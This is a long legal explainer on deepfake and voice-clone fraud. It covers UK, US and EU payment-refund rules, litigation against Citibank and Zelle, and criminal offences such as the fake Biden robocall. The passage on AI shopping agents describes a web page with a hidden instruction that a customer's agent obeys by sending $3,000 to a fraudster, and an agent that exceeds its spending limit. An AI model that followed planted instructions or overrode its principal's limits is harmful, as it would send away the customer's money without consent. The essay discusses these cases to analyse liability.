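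The legal test in each of these calls does not depend on how good the imitation is. Helen may prove that nobody could have told the voice from the real one, but this shows only that she was not foolish. Mrs Philipp lost because she gave Barclays the orders herself, not because she was foolish. The fraudster who deceived her needed only a telephone and a way to fake the caller's number, but a flawless deepfake of a police officer would not have changed who gave the orders.

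Better fakes can still make a claim harder to prove. Anyone relying on the Quincecare duty must point to warning signs that the bank should have noticed, such as RND's dubious utility bill. Image generators can now produce a convincing bill in seconds. A bank that accepts one has less reason to be suspicious, so the victim has less evidence against the bank.

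## Does American payment law protect a customer who was tricked?

American law makes much the same distinction as the UK Supreme Court made in *Philipp*. It protects customers when somebody else takes money from their accounts, but mostly leaves them with the loss when somebody tricks them into paying. American law has two sets of rules for payments, and how much of the loss a customer bears after a theft can depend on which set applies.

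### Two sets of rules

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers most electronic payments from consumers' accounts, including debit-card purchases, cash withdrawals and payments through a phone app. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules, called Regulation E. If a thief makes a payment, a customer who reports it within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. A slower customer can lose up to $500. The $500 cap has one exception. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the bank statement that showed it can lose any amount to later thefts that a timely report would have prevented.

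A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Congress rejected a proposal to make the customer's share of the loss depend on certain kinds of negligence, as federal judge J. Paul Oetken notes in *Opinion and Order* (2025). Even a customer who wrote the PIN on the card keeps the protection, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. British consumers have less protection here, because they can lose their refund through gross negligence.

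The law on wire transfers, which banks send to one another over networks such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, protects banks much more. These transfers are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that the test is whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. If it did, the customer usually bears the loss, even if a thief gave the order.

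If an intruder takes $40,000 from a consumer's account and the consumer tells the bank the next day, the consumer loses no more than $50 under the Act. Under Article 4A, the consumer could lose all $40,000 if the bank checked a password and a one-time code and a court considers those checks reasonable.

### Who pressed "send"?

The Act limits a customer's losses only from an "unauthorized" transfer, meaning one that was "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and brought the consumer no benefit.

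Suppose Helen, the customer in the earlier cloned-voice example, banks in New York. The voice convinces her that her savings are in danger, and she sends $5,000 to a "safe account" through her bank's app. She initiated the transfer herself, so it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer. The consultancy Bankers Compliance gives banks the same reading in *Regulation E*: a customer who hits "send" has authorised the payment, "whether they were tricked or not". Article 4A would not help her either if she had sent the money by wire, because a security procedure is meant to check that an order comes from the customer, and hers did.

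If the voice instead gets Helen to read out a passcode, and the fraudster uses it to make the transfer, the CFPB regards the transfer as unauthorised. In the same call, Helen can lose $50 if she reads out the code or $5,000 if she makes the payment herself.

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation E, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, treats a cash machine withdrawal as unauthorised if a robber forces the customer to make it. It deals with fraud separately, and covers only a fraudster who obtains the card or code and then makes the transfer. A tricked customer's lawyer might argue that the exception for force should cover deception too, because the robbed customer also presses the buttons, and a clever lie can leave a person with as little real choice as a threat. But the drafters considered fraud and did not extend the exception to it.

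### New York v. Citibank

In January 2024 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank over thefts by wire transfer. According to the complaint, as Oetken summarises it, criminals got into customers' online accounts by methods such as impersonating a bank or taking over the customer's phone number. They often moved a customer's savings into one account and then wired the total to an account they had set up.

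The state alleges that Citibank missed suspicious activity, then told victims to visit a branch and sign a notarised affidavit before it would investigate. Doing so could take hours or days, during which the money was moved elsewhere. The bank allegedly used details from the affidavits to refuse refunds, in form letters of a sentence or two.

Citibank asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover wire transfers. The Act excludes transfers that a bank makes "on behalf of a consumer" through a service not designed mainly for consumers. Both sides agree that such services are networks like Fedwire but disagree about how much of the payment the Act excludes.

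Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers* sets out the state's theory, which divides an online wire into three transfers. The customer pays the bank, the bank pays the recipient's bank over the network, and the recipient's bank pays the recipient. Under this theory, the Act excludes only the payment between the banks, so it still covers the intruder's withdrawal from the customer's account. Citibank treats the whole wire, from sender to recipient, as a single excluded transfer.

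In January 2025 Oetken accepted the state's reading. He noted that the exclusion uses "transfers" a second time, to describe what the networks do, and that only banks can use the networks. He also thought that under Citibank's reading, courts would have no way to tell where a wire transfer begins. If one roommate gives another cash to wire the rent to their landlord, handing over the cash is presumably not part of the wire transfer, but Citibank could not explain why.

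Citibank makes the good counterargument that an exclusion covering only payments between banks seems to exclude nothing, because those payments do not touch a consumer's account and the Act would not have covered them anyway. Oetken answered that Congress may have worried about customers who ordered a wire in person at a branch, since the electronic payment that followed might otherwise have fallen under the Act. He added that legislators sometimes include unnecessary words. A federal court in South Carolina followed him, but one in California disagreed in March 2026, in *Jung v. Discover Bank*.

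Adams and Reese report two further arguments that Citibank made on appeal. The first is that regulators have said for decades that Article 4A governs consumers' wires. The second is that Congress gave consumers new protection for payments abroad in 2010, which would have been unnecessary if the Act already covered wires. The second argument is weaker, because the 2010 law also introduced disclosures before each payment, so it would have had a purpose even if the Act already covered wires. Oetken's interpretation fits the words of the exclusion better, but it leaves the exclusion with very little effect.

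Article 4A does not apply to a transfer if the Act governs any part of it, so Oetken dismissed the state's alternative claim under Article 4A. If his reading stands, banks will no longer be able to defend against a consumer's claim over an online wire transfer by showing that their security was reasonable.

He also let the state pursue part of its claim that Citibank had deceived its customers. The bank had allegedly told victims that they could not get a refund because they had been careless, and that it could do nothing without an affidavit, although the Act imposes neither condition. New York's attorney general can sue over repeated deception without proving that the bank knew its statements were false or that anyone relied on them.

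Oetken allowed Citibank to appeal before trial. He did not expect the bank to win but thought its arguments "merit serious consideration", according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, heard the case on 6 April 2026. Perera reported that the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank (*Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, 2026). In May, Cozen O'Connor predicted a decision later in the year (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026), but the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

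The case is about payments that intruders made. If the state wins, a customer who gave a passcode to a caller using a cloned voice could recover most of a stolen wire. The ruling would not help a customer who was persuaded by the same caller to order the wire, because that customer would have initiated the payment.

### Suing over the network

New York's case against Early Warning Services may be more useful to customers who were tricked into sending a payment themselves. The company runs Zelle, a network for quick payments between bank accounts. Regulation E covers payments between individuals on such networks, but it does not entitle these customers to a refund.

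The attorney general is therefore challenging how the company designed and supervised the network. Law360's *New York AG's Zelle Fraud Suit May Proceed, Judge Rules* reports that she accuses it of letting fraud fester there. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) puts the alleged scams at more than $1 billion. In July 2026 a state judge refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. But the state's theory does not depend on who initiated each payment, so it could cover losses outside the Act.

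A Texas man who sued Citibank alone had less success. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed his case in June 2026. He had fallen for a romance scam on social media involving digital collectibles, and he accused the bank of ignoring warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family's trusts.

The two rulings are compatible. A private claimant has to show that the bank owed him a duty over the particular payments he lost, and a list of warning signs does not create one. But an attorney general can sue over a pattern of business conduct that harms the public. Victims cannot bring such a case themselves, so they depend on a public official choosing to do so.

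### When the customer's own AI agent pays

Customers can now give an AI agent access to their accounts to shop or pay bills, so a fraudster may deceive the agent instead of the customer. In November 2026 Citibank added a section on third-party AI agents to its *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*. It cautions customers against using these agents to access their accounts, and makes customers who use them "solely responsible" for the agents' instructions. The bank will treat an instruction as authorised even if it goes beyond what the customer told the agent to do, and accepts no obligation to check the agent's authority. Other large banks are trying to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

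Regulation E might leave the customer with the loss even without these terms. Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her bank login and tells it to buy a laptop for up to $500. A fake online shop tricks the agent into sending $480 for a laptop that does not exist.

The payment is unauthorised only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it. Regulation E, which Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung* reproduces, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software agent does not qualify. If a court regards the agent as the customer's tool, she initiated the payment herself.

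She could argue that the company operating the agent initiated the transfer, since a company is a person under the definition. But there is an exception for anyone the customer has given an "access device", which the CFPB defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account. The CFPB's commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the customer's instructions. The customer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. On that reasoning, she would also bear the loss if the agent ignored her limit and spent $900.

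The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) likewise warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents retail banks, which benefit from this reading, but the commentary supports it.

The customer has a better case if a fraudster takes control of the agent. Suppose the agent visits a web page with a hidden instruction for any AI agent to send $3,000 to a certain account, and the agent obeys. The customer could argue that the fraudster initiated this payment through her agent. The CFPB regards a payment as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and uses its mobile wallet. An agent that holds her login is arguably another "means of access" to her account.

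The bank would reply that the fraudster never had the login. The customer gave it to the agent and the agent sent the money, so the bank would argue that a deceived agent should be treated like a deceived customer. This argument is persuasive in the fake shop case, because the agent was still trying to carry out the customer's instructions, but much less so in the hidden text case, because the text replaced her instructions with the fraudster's.

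Many cases will fall between these two. AI models receive both information and instructions as text, so a message such as "this invoice is overdue, pay it today" can be both a lie and a command. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised, but it may see only a valid login. The best evidence would be the agent's records, which the customer or the agent's developer is more likely to hold than the bank.

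Citibank's new terms cannot settle the question for consumers, because the Act forbids agreements that waive their rights. Oetken considered an older clause under which Citibank treated any instruction given with valid codes as authorised. He let the clause stand only because it did not change the legal definition of an unauthorised transfer. The clause might protect the bank from a breach of contract claim, but not from its duties under the Act. The new clause on AI agents probably has the same limited effect.

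The refusal to investigate is more doubtful. A bank must promptly investigate a consumer's report of an unauthorised payment. Oetken also let the state challenge another clause, which made Citibank's records conclusive unless there was substantial evidence against them. Citibank could argue that its new wording covers only checks before a payment, not reports afterwards. The terms are likely to matter most where the Act gives no protection, as with small-business accounts and, if Citibank wins its appeal, consumers' wire transfers.

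For now, customers may be safer giving an AI shopping agent a payment card than a bank login. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks voluntarily go further than the law requires, for instance by charging cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments. American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. But an agent looking for the lowest price may choose a cheaper payment method that lacks these protections, such as a new crypto system.

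## What happens when lawmakers make banks refund victims?

When the UK Supreme Court rejected Mrs Philipp's main claim in July 2023, it left Parliament and the regulators to decide who should bear losses from APP fraud. Parliament had just instructed the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, to make banks refund victims, and banks have had to do so since 7 October 2024. The European Union is close to adopting a narrower rule. These refund rules are the clearest case so far of new law filling a gap that judges had declined to fill. Someone deceived by a cloned voice can use them in the same way as someone deceived by an ordinary liar, although legislators did not design them for AI.

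### The British scheme

Refunds used to depend on a voluntary code. In 2023 the banks that had signed it refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP fraud. The other firms, apart from one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

The scheme now covers individuals, very small businesses, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. They must have paid from one UK account to another through Faster Payments, which handles most everyday transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large ones. The customer's bank must normally refund them within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, but may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can then collect half of the refund from the firm that received the money. If a customer loses £10,000 and the bank deducts the full excess,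 she gets £9,900 and each firm pays £4,950.

The scheme excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments for something illegal, and transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless somebody else controlled the second account. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a seller, such as a complaint about a builder's poor work, but it covers a customer who paid a supposed builder who never meant to turn up.

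A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or who, through gross negligence, fell short of the regulator's consumer standard of caution. The standard requires customers to pay attention to warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions and agree to a police report. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1* (2023), the bank must show that the customer was grossly negligent. The regulator described this as a "very high bar" that requires a significant degree of carelessness, according to FINTRAIL's *Details of new UK requirements*. Neither the standard nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves.

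### What the refunds have achieved

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks returned £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. Customers made about 438,300 claims, and about 301,500 qualified. Banks rejected only 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

The 88% figure overstates victims' prospects because it leaves out scams the scheme does not cover. Frontier Economics included those scams and found that the share of losses refunded had risen from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they keep records differently.

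APP fraud over Faster Payments also fell in the scheme's first year. Its monthly value was about 21% below the 2023 average, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. The scheme applied to every bank at once, leaving no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall it caused. Frontier points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst, which had the strongest new incentive to reduce it, but firms with unusually bad figures one year often do better the next anyway. Stronger evidence probably comes from the firms themselves, which named the refunds as an important reason for tightening their controls. The early figures also miss many investment scams, because victims can take a long time to realise they have lost their money.

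Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. These figures exclude refunds, which only move a loss from the victim to the banks. However, scams involving payments abroad increased over the same period. If the scheme drove fraudsters to payments abroad, it caused a further £39 million a year in losses. After allowing for those losses, and for £18 million of benefits that have yet to appear in the data, Frontier's estimate ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million.

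Frontier still thinks the scheme did more good than harm, because it expects that AI tools and growing online payments would otherwise have increased fraud. That is plausible, but Frontier could not quantify it. Even if the net benefit were zero, the scheme would have moved losses from people who might lose their savings to firms that can spread the cost over millions of customers.

### The European rule

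The EU's Payment Services Regulation would give a refund to a smaller group of victims. Article 59 of the agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies when three conditions are met:

1. A fraudster pretended to be the consumer's own bank or other payment provider.
2. The fraudster used "communication channels attributed to" that provider, such as its telephone number.
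3. The consumer told the provider without undue delay and reported the fraud to the police.

Within 15 business days, the provider must then either refund the whole payment or give reasons for refusing. It can refuse if the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but it has to prove this. Unlike the British scheme, Article 59 does not make the firm that received the money share the cost, so that firm has less reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers.

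The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026. Jornal Económico's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the text on 1 December. A final vote is due on 14 December, and the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Victims are therefore unlikely to benefit before late 2028.

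Customers whose money a thief takes directly are already much better protected, as a ruling by the EU's highest court shows. In *Tukowiecka*, a Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to an imitation of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and the thief used them to take about €700. She reported this the next day, but the bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

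On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that the only exception is for a bank that reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the national authority. The bank can try to recover the money from a grossly negligent customer later, but it has to prove the negligence. The ruling does not bind English courts, though they may take it into account because the British regulations implemented the same EU directive.

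If the woman had made the €700 transfer herself because of the same lie, the directive would have given her no refund. Article 59 would not help her either, because the fraudster first posed as a buyer and the online marketplace. Victims whom Article 59 does cover must still go to the police and may wait three weeks.

The new regulation would also remove some of the protection the court gave victims of unauthorised payments. Under Article 56, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, and could then refuse to pay. The customer would have to bring a case against the bank, a burden the court wanted to spare customers.

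### Would Mrs Philipp or Arup get a refund?

Mrs Philipp sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates for a man who claimed to work for a financial regulator. Arup's employee in Hong Kong sent about US$25 million on the orders of deepfaked executives. Both paid before any of these rules existed, so the table shows how the rules would have applied if they had been in force and, for the EU rule, if the victims had held accounts in the EU.

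| | British scheme | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Philipp: type of victim | Covered | Covered |
| Mrs Philipp: geography | Not covered, because the money went abroad | Article 59 sets no limit |
| Mrs Philipp: amount | At most £85,000 | No cap |
| Mrs Philipp: who was impersonated | Makes no difference | Not covered, because he did not pose as her bank |
| Arup: type of victim | Not covered, because it is a large company | Not covered, because it is not a consumer |
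| Arup: geography | Not covered, because the employee paid from Hong Kong | Article 59 sets no limit |
| Arup: amount | At most £85,000 | No cap |
| Arup: who was impersonated | Makes no difference | Not covered, because the fraudsters posed as its own staff |

Neither scheme would refund the victims in the two cases that did most to make this kind of fraud famous. The British scheme does cover most of the scams that ordinary customers suffer, and its cap is high enough for more than 99% of qualifying claims, according to Frontier Economics.

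If Mrs Philipp had sent the money to an account in Britain, she could have claimed £85,000, which is the scheme's cap and about 12% of her loss. Slides that the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) showed to payment firms in March 2024 put the cap at £415,000, but the regulator lowered it before the scheme began. Her bank could also have argued that she had been grossly negligent, because a police officer had warned her and the standard of caution covers warnings from the authorities as well as from banks. Under the EU rule, she could have claimed the full £700,000 if the caller had posed as her own bank and used its number.

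Such changes would not help Arup, because legislators have left large companies to protect themselves. Presumably this is because large companies can pay for training and insurance, and can require two people to approve a big transfer. A medium-sized firm with 40 employees may have none of these protections, but it is excluded too.

Helen does much better. In the earlier example, a fraudster imitated her bank using a cloned voice, and she sent £50,000 to a "safe account". If that account was in Britain, she should get back at least £49,900. In the EU she could recover everything, but perhaps only if the call appeared to come from her bank. A fraudster who clones the voice of a bank employee she knows and calls from an unfamiliar mobile number has imitated a person, but arguably has not used a channel attributed to the bank. Helen could then have less protection than if a less convincing caller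 had used the bank's number.

The EU rule would also exclude her if the caller imitated her grandson and asked for bail money. The British scheme covers that call just as it covers one from someone posing as a bank employee.

### Can believing a deepfake be gross negligence?

In Britain, a bank should not be able to refuse a refund for gross negligence just because the customer believed a deepfake. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) limits gross negligence to failures to meet the four parts of the standard of caution, and none of them requires a customer to recognise a fake. Only the duty to pay attention to warnings applies before the customer sends the money, so a bank that blames the customer for making the payment has to show that she ignored a warning.

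The case is harder when the customer gets a good warning but believes the deepfake instead. Suppose Helen's bank stops the transfer and tells her that no bank ever asks customers to move money to a safe account. The caller, using a cloned voice, tells her that the warning is automatic and that dishonest staff at the bank are behind it. The better the imitation, the more understandable her trust in it, and the harder it is to call her grossly negligent. But the warning gave her a chance to protect herself without having to judge whether the voice was real, by hanging up and calling the number on her card. A victim who ignores a warning that describes the exact trick is in a weaker position than one who clicks past a general notice about fraud.

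Banks rarely try this argument or rarely succeed with it. In the first quarter of 2026, they rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2% of the total, for lack of caution, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Customers can challenge a rejection through the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves such disputes.

Article 59 does not limit gross negligence in this way, so a bank in the EU could argue that believing the call was grossly negligent. That argument should be hard to make if the number was right and the voice was convincing. The bank must also ask the consumer what happened before reaching a conclusion, and it cannot treat her silence as proof against her.

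The quality of a fake would not have affected Mrs Philipp's claim in court, but it does matter when a refund depends on how careless the victim was. At present a convincing fake helps the victim, though this may not last. As more people learn that software can copy any voice, banks will argue that a familiar voice is no longer a good reason to send £50,000 without checking.

### Careless customers and absent platforms

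The banks' main objection to refunds was moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many firms thought customers would have too little reason to be careful, especially if only gross negligence counted against them. HSF Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024) criticises the bar as "very low for consumers" and "very high" for payment firms. The regulator added the excess and the cap partly to meet this concern.

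There is little sign so far that customers have become careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in their behaviour had affected the level of fraud. The regulator also points to the low rate of rejected claims, but this is weak evidence because banks can reject a claim only for gross negligence, not ordinary carelessness. Only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, so most could not have been relying on a refund. Customers could still become less careful as more of them learn about it.

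The prospect of a refund is more likely to make people careless with some scams than with others. Somebody who has found a suspiciously cheap phone online might consider whether her bank would refund her, but somebody who thinks she is rescuing her savings from a thief does not. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams, but Frontier does not attribute the rise to carelessness.

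The scheme has a clearer effect on banks. Before it began, the firms that held fraudsters' accounts generally paid nothing to victims who sent money to those accounts. They now pay half of each refund, so they have a reason to check new customers and freeze suspicious accounts. English law had given them very little reason to do so, as the Hamblins discovered when they tried to sue Moorwand.

But banks see only the last step of most scams. Fraudsters find their victims through social media, online adverts, text messages and phone calls, and the companies that carry these pay nothing under the British scheme. Some of the people Frontier interviewed argued that this leaves out the firms best placed to stop fraud early. The usual reply is that banks can act at once, since every one of these scams needs a payment. That is a good reason to include banks, but it doesn't justify leaving out the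 other companies.

The EU has gone further. Telephone companies would have to take measures against faked caller numbers. The largest platforms and search engines would have to ask advertisers of regulated financial services for proof of authorisation and turn away those who provide none. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that had been told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would also be liable to banks that have refunded defrauded customers. Articles 59a and 59b, which contain the platforms' main duties, do not give banks a right to compensation, so a bank would have to base its claim on another provision.

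This liability may matter less than it seems because it depends on both a warning and a refund. A platform would owe nothing for customers who lost money before anybody reported an advert. Article 59 requires refunds only when a fraudster poses as the victim's bank, and many of those frauds begin with a call or a text message. A deepfake of a celebrity recommending an investment is much more likely to appear on a platform, but the victim's bank would not have to refund her and so would have nothing to reclaim from the platform. Regulators may put more pressure on platforms than banks do. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reported on 3 December that the European Commission had accused Meta of failing to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from scam adverts.

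Australia and Singapore make compensation depend on fault. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 lets the government impose duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, and victims can claim from a firm that breaches its duties. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, the bank pays if it failed in its duties, for example by not sending a payment alert. If only the telephone company failed, it pays, and if neither did, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers cases where a thief obtained and used the victim's login details, so it would not help Helen if she sent the money herself.

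Both systems spread responsibility beyond the banks and reward firms that take precautions. But they make a victim's compensation depend on what went wrong inside a company, and the company has most of the evidence. Under the British scheme, by contrast, Helen gets her refund even if both banks did everything right.

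## Is it a crime to imitate someone's voice or face?

In England and the United States, it is not generally a crime to imitate someone, as comedians do, with or without AI. Criminal liability depends on what the imitator was trying to achieve. Cloning a voice to trick people out of money is fraud, but cloning it to keep voters at home, torment a relative or amuse friends may be a narrower offence or no offence at all.

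### Imitation for money

In England the usual charge is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant:

1. made a representation that was untrue or misleading;
2. knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading;
3. acted dishonestly by the standards of ordinary people; and
4. intended, by making it, to gain money or other property, or to make somebody else lose it or risk losing it.

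A caller who clones the voice of Helen's grandson and asks her for £3,000 in bail money commits fraud under the Fraud Act 2006. The Act covers implied representations, so even if he never gives a name, saying "Gran, it's me" in that voice counts as claiming to be the grandson. His dishonesty, his knowledge that the claim is false and his intent to gain are easy to prove. Unlike a claimant in deceit, the prosecution doesn't have to show that Helen believed the caller or lost anything, so he is guilty even if she hangs up. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The Act also covers false representations to machines, such as a cloned voice played to a bank's voice-recognition system.

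American federal prosecutors would charge the caller with wire fraud. They would have to prove a scheme to get money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, a falsehood important enough to influence the victim's decision, and an electronic communication sent across state or national borders to carry out the scheme. The communication can consist of "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds", so a deepfake video and a cloned voice qualify. The scheme does not have to succeed. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank.

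Both offences apply only to schemes aimed at money or property. If a competitor clones a finance director's voice to find out next year's prices, an English prosecutor would have to argue that the competitor meant to turn the prices into money, because English courts do not normally treat information as property. An American prosecutor has an easier case, since the US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a business's confidential information counts as property.

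### Imitation for other purposes

Impersonation offences centre on the pretence itself and cover some deception that fraud law does not. The main American example is false personation of a federal officer. The prosecution must prove that the defendant pretended to be an officer or employee acting under the authority of the United States, and then either acted in that role or used the pretence to demand or obtain something of value. The maximum prison sentence is three years. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that the officer need not exist, so a defendant who invents an "Agent Miller" can commit the offence without cloning anyone's voice.

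In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. The impersonator did not have to ask for money to break this law. Someone who poses as Rubio and asks a foreign minister to continue a conversation on a messaging app is arguably acting as secretary of state.

England has a similar offence of impersonating a police officer. Since 2024 it has also been an offence there for someone to send a message they know is false, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. That could cover someone who uses a daughter's cloned voice to tell her parents she is dying. Separate offences cover sexual deepfakes, but Solicitors Journal describes other harmful deepfakes as still "problematic for prosecutors".

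The table applies the three main offences to four uses of a voice clone, as if each had happened where the offence applies.

| Use of the clone | Fraud by false representation | Wire fraud | False personation of a federal officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "grandson" asks for bail money | Yes | Yes | No |
| A "secretary of state" asks a minister for a private talk | No, unless money is the aim | No, unless money or property is the aim | Probably |
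| A "president" tells party supporters not to vote in a primary | No | No | Doubtful, because he may be speaking as a politician and not using any power of office |
| A "friend" gives a comic speech at a birthday party | No | No | No |

### The fake Biden robocall

The third row describes a real case. On 21 January 2024, two days before the Democratic presidential primary in New Hampshire, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used one of Biden's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and asked people to "save your vote for the November election". It also said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC)'s *Forfeiture Order* (2024) counts 9,581 calls.

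Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. A New Orleans magician made the recording for $150, using ElevenLabs software. Kramer also made the calls appear to come from a number belonging to the family of an organiser who was trying to get Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. He told investigators that this was "a deliberate move". According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, Kramer had previously worked for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied any involvement.

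Kramer asked nobody for money, so New Hampshire's prosecutors turned to election law. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) sets out the two offences:

- **Voter suppression**, a felony, means knowingly trying to prevent or deter someone from voting by using deceptive or misleading information.
- **Impersonating a candidate**, a misdemeanour, means placing a telephone call in which the caller "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

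The state first brought 13 felony and 13 misdemeanour charges, one of each for each of 13 voters in four counties. By the trial there were 11 of each. Each felony carried a sentence of up to seven years, and each misdemeanour up to a year.

Kramer admitted arranging the call. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that he testified he wanted to warn people about AI and thought of the call as "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not approved the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. Biden had moved the party's first primary elsewhere and had not put his name on New Hampshire's ballot, although he won there on write-in votes. The defence also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden, who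 had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges.

The argument about the missing name is weak, because a voice and a catchphrase can identify a person as well as a name does. The argument about Biden's candidacy is better, because the offence concerns posing as a candidate, and Biden was seeking re-election but had not entered this contest. The suppression charge was also difficult, because much of the message was political opinion. The part easiest to attack as false was the suggestion that people who voted in January could not vote in November.

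Nobody knows which of these points persuaded the jury, because American juries do not give reasons. Ramer writes that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but they may instead have doubted that Kramer meant to keep anyone from voting, or sympathised with him. The verdict sets no precedent, so it does not establish that cloning a president's voice is lawful, and prosecutors could bring the same charges in a similar case. The trial does show a drawback of defining an offence narrowly, because Kramer had admitted to the fake and the lawyers argued instead about the status of a primary and the meaning of "candidate".

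A British prosecutor might avoid that argument. The Elections Act 2022 made it an offence to try to influence whether people vote by deceiving them about how an election is run, regardless of who the speaker claims to be. A court would still have to decide whether "save your vote" was a statement about how the election worked.

The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false telephone number, not for the voice. Federal law forbids callers to display misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC treated a cloned voice as possible further evidence of bad intent, not as a separate violation. If Kramer had displayed his own number, this law would not have applied. A different statute restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC had confirmed in February 2024 that this includes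 AI voices. But the FCC did not accuse Kramer of breaking that statute, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

Kramer never gave the FCC a substantive answer, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued him in federal court, mainly under voting-rights and robocall laws. He apparently did not defend that case either. The judge ordered him to pay the three voters a total of $22,500, which he also said he would not pay. So the findings against Kramer come from proceedings where nobody argued his side, and the only tribunal that heard his defence acquitted him.

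### Is the person imitated a victim?

English ministers asked Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister who specialises in financial crime, whether the law of fraud needed updating. He finished his report, *Fraud in the Digital Age* (Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, 2026), in December 2025, and the government published it in July 2026. It contains 47 recommendations, according to LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC* (2026).

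Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026) reports Fisher's view that the Fraud Act is broadly fit for purpose and covers the vast majority of new forms of fraud. The main question in most trials will still be whether the defendant was dishonest and meant to make a gain or cause a loss. In the case of Helen's "grandson", for example, the cloned voice made no difference to any element of the offence.

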